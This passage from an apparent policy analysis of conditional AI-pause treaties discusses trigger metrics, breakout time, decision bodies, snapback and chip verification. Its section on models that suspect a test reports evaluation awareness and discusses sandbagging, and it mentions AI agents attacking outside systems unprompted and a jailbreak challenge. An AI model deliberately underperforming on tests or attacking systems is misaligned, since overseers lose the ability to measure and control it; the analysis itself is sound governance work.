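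The 50% time horizon has the advantages, as a trigger, of being a single number on a scale that politicians can understand and of having risen steadily enough for people to see a threshold coming. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

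The full title of their article adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", a problem that had been growing all year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By March, the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

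An interval that wide could paralyse an agreement. If the threshold had been 24 hours, one government could have said in March that the model was far below it and another that it was far above, and both would have been within the margin of error. At the doubling time of 3.6 months used in section four, the rise from 5.3 to 66 hours would take:

log₂(66 ÷ 5.3) × 3.6 ≈ 13 months

The measurement therefore left about a year of uncertainty over when the restrictions should begin. New tasks have since raised the ceiling, but 27 hours on the new set may not equal 27 hours on the old one. A treaty would have to name a set of tasks, keep it secret so nobody could train on it, and provide for replacing it about once a year.

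The time horizon also measures only part of the danger. METR's November tests included work that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of 27 hours on programming tasks may be unable to do three days of a researcher's work. It might also be very good at writing software but no help to someone making a pathogen.

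### AI's share of AI research

If the main fear is that AI systems will build their successors faster than people can supervise, a trigger could measure how much of that work AI already does. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this measurement along with two others, which cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

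Anthropic got the 26% by having its own models rate how far Claude had led the work. Models can assess far more work than people could read, but they might judge Claude too generously, and another company's models might apply a different standard. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as "led". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. A company could report the share of its code that AI wrote if it wanted to look automated, or the share of projects that AI led from start to finish if it wanted to avoid a trigger.

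The same share can also mean very different speeds. Suppose that AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

At 26% this is only 1.35, but it reaches 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. Moving the threshold from 25% to 50% could leave little time after it is reached, even though it might look like a modest concession in a negotiation. The share at Anthropic rose by about 25 points in six months.

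Measuring the acceleration directly would avoid some of this. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). It also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The simple formula gives less than a doubling for 26%, perhaps because it leaves out AI's help with work that people lead.

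The main difficulty for a treaty is access to evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR had seen that evidence, but a Chinese government that had to accept restrictions because of an American company's figures would probably see less, and American officials would face the same problem with Chinese companies' figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

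### Serious incidents

A real accident would persuade people who wouldn't be convinced by any test score. The Hugging Face incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing, and nobody had to argue about whether the agents' ability would carry over from a test to the real world.

Incidents often come too late to be useful triggers, though. The first clear sign that a model can help make a pathogen might be an epidemic. A trigger that counted near misses would activate the agreement earlier, but the parties would have to define a near miss. The agents in the Hugging Face case did little damage, and it isn't obvious whether a treaty should judge them by the damage or by what they tried to do.

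An incident trigger would also discourage a company from reporting an accident, because doing so would bring restrictions on itself and everyone else, while keeping quiet would let it continue. A saboteur might stage an incident to stop a rival's work. A year without incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody was looking for them. It therefore seems sensible to let an incident bring the restrictions forward, but not to require one before they take effect.

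### Breakout time

Each of these measures still needs a threshold. One way to choose it is to estimate how long a cheater would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. In arms control, this is called the breakout time.

The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American officials thought that Iran could then make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, and they wanted to extend this "breakout time" to at least a year. The deal did so partly by cutting the number of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds for ten years. It also capped enrichment at 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. All these limits were far below what a bomb requires, to give inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to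 respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded the limits, and by 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

A proposal posted on LessWrong in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, applies this idea to AI. It would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous level, defined as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to help carry out attacks with biological weapons. The long period allows for error, because governments would still have time to act if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but may not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

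Unlike uranium, a permitted AI model can help with the work of getting further. Suppose that a covert team is four equal steps from danger and each step takes nine months. The breakout time is 36 months. Now suppose that the better model produced by each step makes the next one a third faster:

9 + 6 + 4 + 2.7 ≈ 22 months

The parties would have to set the limit about one step lower to restore the three years. The previous step would take 13.5 months at the same rate, which brings the total to about 35 months. A higher limit therefore shortens the breakout time because a cheating party has less progress left to make and starts with AI that is better at helping with research.

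The proposal's author contrasts this with uranium, where every pound takes the same work. That is true for each pound enriched to a given purity, but the work is not spread evenly across levels of purity. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is why the deal restricted uranium that was useless for a bomb. Uranium differs from AI mainly because enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges.

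METR's scale gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that danger begins at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. For a breakout time of T months and a doubling time of d months, the highest safe limit is:

2,000 hours ÷ 2^(T/d)

| Doubling time | Limit for a two-year breakout | Limit for a three-year breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 186 hours | 57 hours |
| 3.6 months | 20 hours | 2 hours |
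| 1.8 months | 12 minutes | 7 seconds |

If the doubling time were still seven months, public models that can do 27-hour tasks would be well within either limit. At the current rate, they already exceed both. If AI assistance halved the doubling time again, even the two-year limit would rule out models from early 2025, some of which could do tasks of about an hour and a half.

The danger level of 2,000 hours is only an assumption, and a secret team would not progress as fast as the whole industry does now. Its speed would depend partly on the treaty's chip limits. If those limits slowed the team so that its models' time horizon doubled every seven months, the parties could permit models with a time horizon of 186 hours instead of 20. They would need to negotiate the capability threshold and the chip limits together, because a lower limit on one allows a higher limit on the other.

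If the safe limit is below the capabilities of existing models, the parties would have to delete models. The LessWrong author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion couldn't reduce capabilities below those of the best models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall those weights. The author puts these models six to eight months behind the leaders.

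Negotiators would also find it harder to agree on a breakout time than in 2015. Physicists can calculate one for uranium from the number and type of centrifuges and the stock of material. There is no such formula for AI, and a government that disliked an estimate could reasonably dispute its assumptions. For a conditional agreement, breakout time is probably most useful as an argument for setting the threshold early. The same author expects full self-improvement within one to two years. If that forecast is right, a trigger designed to activate two years beforehand should already have fired.

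### Models that suspect a test

A threshold based on capability relies on tests showing what models can do. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it would sabotage its instructions given the chance. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence if the model thought somebody might be checking.

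The 96% figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested, behaved differently because of its suspicion, or hid any ability. It comes from one model and one kind of test, so it may not apply to others, such as a test of biological skills. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model considers the same possibility in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test nearly everywhere, it might behave well nearly everywhere, and the tests would still be a fair guide.

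Sandbagging would matter more for a trigger, because it would undermine the one result that Righetti considers reliable. In the example with 100 models, suppose that half of the 20 dangerous ones recognised the test and failed on purpose. The chance that a failing model was dangerous would rise from 2% to 18%, just below the testers' starting estimate of 20%, so a failed test would be almost no evidence of safety. There is no evidence that models do this so often. But a treaty whose restrictions depended on a test would give a model with its own goals a reason to fail, and developers who wanted to continue would have little reason to investigate a low score.

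A trigger based on compute avoids the risk that a model will deliberately hold back on a test, because a model cannot change the number of operations used to train it. Records of a model's real work inside a company are also harder to distort than test results, because a model that held back at work would be less useful to its developer.

### A trigger with three indicators

Each measure has a different weakness, so an obvious remedy is to combine several. Anthropic proposes considering together what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new systems, instead of setting a limit on loss. It also proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

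Suppose A and B agree that the restrictions begin when any two of three indicators reach their thresholds. A, which is more worried, proposes a version that would take effect early, and B proposes one that would take effect later.

| Indicator | Early version | Late version | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon of the best public model | 24 hours | 160 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Share of AI research led by AI at any company | 25% | 50% | 26% at Anthropic in August |
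| AI agents attack outside computer systems unprompted | Any damage | A death, or $1 billion in damage | Little damage, in the Hugging Face incident |

All three indicators have reached A's thresholds. The incident had already happened, so the early version would have activated in September 2026, when Anthropic published its August figure. None of the indicators has reached B's thresholds, so the late version would still be inactive.

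The agreement might not stay dormant for long. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would rise from 27 to 160 hours in about nine months, by August 2027. An extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading research at Anthropic by mid-2027. If both trends continued, the late version would fire in about August 2027 even if no serious accident had happened. A and B could therefore argue for months over thresholds that differ by a factor of two or more, although the choice would change the starting date by less than a year.

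The early version is less sensitive to a single error than a trigger with one indicator would be. Anthropic's 26% is only one point above the threshold, and a stricter definition of "led" could easily bring it below, but the other two indicators would still be enough. However, METR's 27 hours is also close to its threshold of 24, and if both figures were slight overestimates, accurate ones would not have fired the trigger. The parties would also need to agree on who interprets such borderline figures.

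Suppose that each indicator has an 80% chance of catching real danger in time and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. Two of three would catch the danger with a probability of:

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

By the same calculation, using three indicators instead of one reduces the false alarm rate, f, from 10% to about 3%. In section three, B gained from signing only if r was greater than 0.5 + 2f. With one indicator, r is 0.8 and must exceed 0.7, so B barely gains. With three, r is 0.90 and must exceed only about 0.56.

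The errors in these indicators would not really be independent. A model that deliberately underperformed on tests would lower its measured time horizon, and if it also rated its own company's research, it could understate the share led by AI. A secretive company could keep its best model from testers, understate how much research the model did and conceal an accident. The parties would do better to replace one of the indicators with something outside the companies' control, such as growth in computing power that inspectors can observe directly, even though it tracks the danger less closely.

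## Who would decide when restrictions start and end?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research, one percentage point above the threshold that state A proposed. If officials in state B thought the true figure was 24%, someone would have to decide whether the threshold had been crossed before anyone was obliged to stop. The agreement could leave that decision to an automatic rule, an expert panel, the national safety institutes or a vote of governments.

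| Decider | Who can block a finding | Likely target of pressure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Nobody, once the figure is out | The company and testers who produce the figure | Same day |
| Expert panel | Enough members to prevent a majority | Members, through the governments that appoint them and the companies that employ them | Days to weeks |
| Network of safety institutes | In practice, the institute in the developer's own country | Institute heads, through budgets and appointments | Weeks, if they must test a model |
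| Political vote | Any state with a veto | Ministers, from companies, voters and allies | Days, or never |

If restrictions started automatically, the parties would have to settle disputes about measurement when they drafted the agreement. Suppose the threshold were a time horizon of 24 hours. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, would not have triggered the restrictions, but the top of its range, 66 hours, would have. The text would therefore have to specify which figure to use, who does the testing and when the result is published. After that, nobody could override the result, even if the tester had made an obvious spreadsheet error. A company could still delay the result by submitting its model late.

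A panel can notice the mistake and weigh evidence that the drafters didn't foresee. But independent members would be hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of those who do have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would be restricting.

The safety institutes already have staff and tests. Under the 2025 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, they would make the finding that triggers a pause, and governments would carry it out. But Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests need security clearance and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own jurisdiction. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. If the American institute found an American model safe, its Chinese counterpart could not run those tests itself to check the finding. The British and American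 institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic together, which shows that joint work is possible, at least between close allies.

Governments have to enforce the restrictions, so one advantage of a vote is that those who must act have already agreed to do so. But a vote also gives the most power to the state with the most to lose. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China vetoes, and the country whose company had just built the most capable model would have the strongest reason to block a finding.

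### How often would they be wrong?

Suppose one model in ten is over the capability threshold, and a panel's test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 over the threshold and 90 of the 900 others, so a positive finding is right only 80 ÷ 170 ≈ 47% of the time. If a second panel tests the same models independently, the result depends on how the agreement combines the two panels' findings.

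| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Other models flagged | Chance that a finding is right | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20% |
| Both panels must agree | 64 | 9 | 88% | 36% |
| Either panel is enough | 96 | 171 | 36% | 4% |

Giving the American and Chinese institutes a veto each is the same as requiring both panels to agree. This rule makes a finding hard to dismiss, but it misses more than a third of the dangerous models, even if neither institute ever votes for political reasons.

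Which rule is better depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, each state lost 10 units from restrictions and avoided a loss of 20 if the model was dangerous, so restrictions were worth starting only if the chance of danger was above 50%. A joint finding easily meets that standard, and a finding by a single panel just misses it. If the loss is 1,000, as in the case for restricting training now, the standard falls to 1%. A model that a single panel has cleared still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. A government that believes the loss would be 1,000 should therefore want a second panel to clear the model too, and let either panel start the restrictions.

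The choice is less difficult with more panels. The next table covers five institutes, assuming they have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance that a finding is right | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% |
| 4 | 99% | 26% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% |

A simple majority of five institutes misses only slightly more dangerous models than a rule that requires a finding from just one of two panels, and its findings are more reliable than those of two panels that must agree. It is also less vulnerable to pressure. If one government orders its institute always to vote no, a three-vote majority still catches 82% of the dangerous models, while a unanimous yes vote becomes impossible.

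All these figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent, which they would not be if the institutes shared methods. If the second of two panels copied the first in half of all cases, a joint finding would be right only 59% of the time, and the panels would still miss 28% of the dangerous models. A model that recognised a standard test and failed it on purpose might fool all five institutes. Using different tests would help, but would make the institutes' results harder to compare.

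False alarms also add up, because one finding binds everyone. Suppose that testers examine 20 models a year, two of them over the threshold. The chance that at least one of the other 18 sets off a false alarm is:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

That figure assumes one panel. It rises to 98% if either of two panels is enough, and falls to 17% if both must agree. Requiring both to agree would still catch at least one of the two dangerous models 87% of the time. If any single model can activate the agreement, this rule is therefore less risky than its 36% miss rate suggests, provided that the first dangerous model does no great harm before testers catch the second.

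### Must someone show danger, or safety?

In the two-panel example, the panels disagree about 194 of the 1,000 models, of which 32 (about 16%) are dangerous. The developers of those 194 models can continue if the burden of proof is on whoever claims the models are dangerous, but must stop if they have to show that the models are safe.

Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, with Miotti and Wasil, who would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators commonly do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that no developer can currently do this and suggest that regulators might rely on broader risk assessments instead.

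The evidence for safety could improve with time. A developer might now argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability, and later support the argument with mathematical proofs about how the model behaves. Until such proofs are available, strictly requiring proof of safety would stop nearly every frontier model, so the agreement would hardly be conditional.

The burden of proof also affects how much a company wants testers to know. A company gains by sharing as little as possible when testers must show that its model is dangerous, but withholding evidence only prolongs the pause when the company must show that the model is safe. This is a strong reason to put at least part of the burden on developers, for instance by treating a refusal to give testers access as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. State B might accept that rule more readily than a general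 presumption of danger, because its companies could avoid the penalty by giving access.

### A yes-or-no question in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) makes this kind of decision about disease. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", usually after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The country with the outbreak has a right to be consulted, but it cannot block the declaration. If it disagrees with the Director-General, the matter goes to the committee after 48 hours.

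A WHO emergency declaration leads only to non-binding recommendations, a much weaker measure than a halt to AI training. Even so, the WHO's emergency committee split over whether to recommend one for the new coronavirus when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members favoured a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Several members thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision (WHO, 2020). The committee asked for an intermediate level of alert, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency.

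China had 557 confirmed cases at the time. A week later it had 7,711, and 18 other countries had a total of 83, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020). This time the committee agreed that there was an emergency, and the Director-General declared one. Some of the rise presumably came from wider testing, but a week was a long delay, and there was no intermediate step to take in the meantime.

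In 2024, states adopted amendments that created a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. An outbreak qualifies if it is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so, and if it requires a rapid international response. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing level. They may have feared that officials would use an alert with few consequences too often. For AI, a lower level could require more frequent testing and advance notice of training runs, which would give a divided panel something to agree on while it waited for better evidence.

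The Director-General has also acted without the committee's support. In July 2022 the committee could not agree on whether to declare monkeypox an emergency (WHO, 2022). Nine of its 15 members opposed a declaration, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022). The Director-General declared an emergency anyway, which DW's *Monkeypox* (2022) described as a first.

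In May 2026 the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before the committee had met, the first time this had happened, according to WHO (2026). Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo and two in Uganda. But Congo already had 246 suspected cases, and eight of its first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The committee agreed with the declaration two days later.

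The concern was justified. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. But a quick determination is of limited use if the people who have to act on it cannot. The early declaration did not stop the epidemic, and WHO considers insecurity in the region the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

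A single official who hears the experts but may overrule them can act quickly and is hard to block. Governments probably accept this in public health because a declaration obliges them to do so little. The United States and China seem very unlikely to give one person the power to stop frontier training for long, though MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body tighten limits for thirty days.

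### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran solved the problem of blocking by reversing the default. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, lifted earlier UN sanctions and set out a way to restore them, called snapback:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
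3. If it passes none, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member of the Council could veto the resolution in the second step. Russia and China could not use this procedure to block the return of the old sanctions on Iran, although they could normally have blocked new ones.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mainly because they thought the United States no longer had the right to use it. The Council took no action, and the next American administration withdrew the claim.

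France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium, but the parties reached no agreement. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

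The three European states and the United States maintain that the sanctions on Iran are in force, but Iran, Russia and China dispute this. They argue that the European states had no right to complain, having broken their own commitments and skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. In October 2025, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with all its restrictions.

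In an AI version, any party could submit evidence that the trigger had been reached, and the restrictions would begin after 30 days unless the parties voted to keep the agreement dormant. If each party could veto that decision, any one of them could start the restrictions alone. This is equivalent to letting either panel trigger the restrictions, which would miss few dangers but produce many false alarms. Complaining would be a bigger sacrifice for an AI power than it was for the Europeans, because the restrictions would bind the complainant too. But a country that was behind might willingly stop its own training to stop the leader's.

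The dispute over Iran shows that snapback can prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but cannot make an unwilling government apply them. If China invoked an AI snapback and the United States called it invalid, the two countries that matter most would disagree about whether any restrictions were in force. Clearer drafting could help, particularly on who may complain and whether a state that has broken the agreement itself loses that right.

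The sanctions that snapback restored were already written out in full, so nobody had to negotiate them under pressure. That feature is worth copying in any case, and an AI agreement could do so by including the full text of its restrictions in an annex.

### When should the restrictions end?

Most proposals give far more attention to starting restrictions than to ending them. Finke considers how to end an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute. A few countries outside the agreement can still build frontier AI, though with much less capacity. The parties would normally lift the restrictions gradually, raising the cap each time they satisfied a condition, until it was so high that the agreement had in effect ended.

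Finke judges possible release conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the parties can meet the condition only if the risk has really fallen, even though companies will work hard to satisfy its wording and others may try to keep the restrictions in place.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the parties have met it.
- **Sovereignty:** a state has a plausible way out if its view of AI changes, and so has less reason to break the agreement.
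- **Precedent:** states have used something similar successfully.

The grades below are Finke's. "Preparedness" covers both technical safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI.

| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
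| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No release condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, the fixed time limit has the highest total, 9 out of 12. However, Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If those are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness scores highest, with 23 points to the time limit's 19. Finke's ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and governments that fear it less might well prefer a fixed time limit.

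Developers who expected the restrictions to end after a fixed term could spend the last year collecting data and preparing to start the largest possible training run the day after they ended.

Expert consensus is one way to judge preparedness. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and the parties could lift the restrictions once they no longer made much difference to that chance. Finke expects governments to dislike this, since a government might worry more about unemployment than the council did, or be more or less cautious. Governments would keep more control if they gave the council a list of technical problems and had it decide only whether researchers had solved them.

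Safety progress could also be judged by a practical test. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been the condition for lifting restrictions, the parties would have lifted them just before learning that the protection had failed. Such a test should therefore probably stay open for months, with large rewards for anyone who defeats the protection.

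A year without AI incidents would be weaker evidence, because models built under the restrictions reveal little about the models developers would build without them. It would also be hard to achieve. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the condition would have to count only incidents above a minimum level of harm. If ending the restrictions required a particular country to join a global development project, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

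### How earlier treaties ended

Past agreements offer little guidance on release conditions. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological, climate and ozone treaties and found none that specified what it would have to achieve before it ended. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has served its purpose.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, would continue after 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for all parties. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a term of 15 years. Its successor, New START, had a term of ten years, with one extension of up to five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

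Many treaties also let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on this ground in 2002, because it wanted to build defences against missiles from other countries. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many parties still do not recognise its departure. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12 months' notice, and a state at war when the notice ends must stay until the conflict is over.

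Even without an exit clause, the general law of treaties allows states to end an agreement by consent or, in rare cases, because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks one likely case of such a change is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than those inside it.

### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke's recommendation combines several of these options. The restrictions would last five years. A new organisation would spend that time proposing release conditions that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

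The approval requirement is meant to prevent conditions that are too strict or too lax, because some governments will be more worried than others. But it also means the restrictions could end by default, which is dangerous. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition, refuse to extend and wait for the five years to run out. The burden of proof then falls on those who think AI is still dangerous. Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties could be enough to approve the move to the next phase, and applying the same rule to extensions would help. Keeping the cap in place until the parties approve a condition for raising it would help more, although fewer governments might sign.

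A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The parties need to be free to respond by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completion of any frontier data centre so far took about four, so Finke recommends four. In a study of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had a notice period of four months or less. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

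The calculation depends on the cap. Finke assumes one near the size of a present-day frontier run. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, a newcomer with chips like those in the hundred-day run would need:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 290 chips

Those would fit in an existing building, so the newcomer could begin within weeks, and a four-month notice period would be too long. The scenario also assumes that the parties notice the construction on its first day. If they learned of it two months later, the newcomer could start training two months before they were free to. Tracking chip sales would give earlier warning and let the parties agree on a longer notice period without falling behind.

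### Should the body that starts restrictions also end them?

WHO's Director-General both declares and ends health emergencies, on advice from the same committee. This is practical because the people who made the first finding already know the evidence, and no second body could define an emergency differently. WHO's recommendations also lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so a declaration can't continue just because nobody reviews it.

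Deciding when to end AI restrictions might require a different judgment from deciding when to start them. Restrictions would start because of what models can do, and those abilities will not disappear during a pause. Lifting them would depend mainly on whether safeguards have caught up, which calls for different evidence and partly different experts. A panel that has just stopped a very large industry may also find it hard to admit that it was wrong. Or it may be too eager to lift the restrictions if governments and companies know which dozen people to pressure.

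One panel could start a 30-day pause, and an independent panel could then review the finding and decide whether the pause continues. With the error rates used earlier, the first panel would pause 170 of the 1,000 models. The second would lift 97 of these pauses and confirm the other 73, of which 88% would concern dangerous models. This is as accurate as requiring both panels to agree at the outset, but the restrictions begin at once and most false alarms last only a month.

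The remaining weakness is that 16 of the 97 models released would be dangerous. A government that expected a loss of 20 might tolerate a 16% risk, while one that feared a loss of 1,000 would not. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the second panel, after the first finding, to keep the pause in place until it was satisfied that the model was safe. If both panels confirmed a finding, governments would probably insist on making the final decision to release themselves. Requiring a qualified majority for that decision would be safer than letting any single state end the restrictions or keep them forever.

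## How could states check one another before and after the trigger?

Whoever decides whether the threshold has been crossed needs evidence, including knowledge of which models exist. Before the trigger, the parties therefore need access to each other's best models, including unreleased ones. After the trigger, they mainly need to know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for.

Unreleased models make it difficult for states to tell during the dormant phase whether the threshold has been passed. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 80 hours. The best public models can do 27-hour tasks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company's internal model that is six months ahead would have a time horizon of about 86 hours, and only the company would know that the threshold had been passed.

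Testers have to run a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. Counting chips is not enough, because training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability. Testers also have to know that they have the right model, and both sides need to keep their secrets during the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Testers would check that the weights inside it match the weights the company uses. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state. Getting a model to show everything it can do is still an unsolved problem.

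If a company never declares its best model, inspectors need other clues. Chip records are also useful in the dormant phase, because a company that cannot explain what 10,000 of its chips did for three months may have trained an undeclared model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also lists testing declared models for unexplained gains in ability.

In the active phase, model tests help less, since no government would submit a model it had trained illegally. But a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. If the parties can locate nearly all of these chips and confirm that they are being used for permitted work, too few remain for a forbidden run.

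### Finding the chips

The simplest method is a registry. Chip owners report what they have and where it is, inspectors visit and check the unique identifiers on a random sample, and cameras watch the racks and exits. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible today if governments let the inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Governments could practise before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes using video inspections and remote walk-throughs to check that exported chips are where they should be, and suggests that the same methods could later be used for AI agreements.

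New chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory, but chips that owners already have are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

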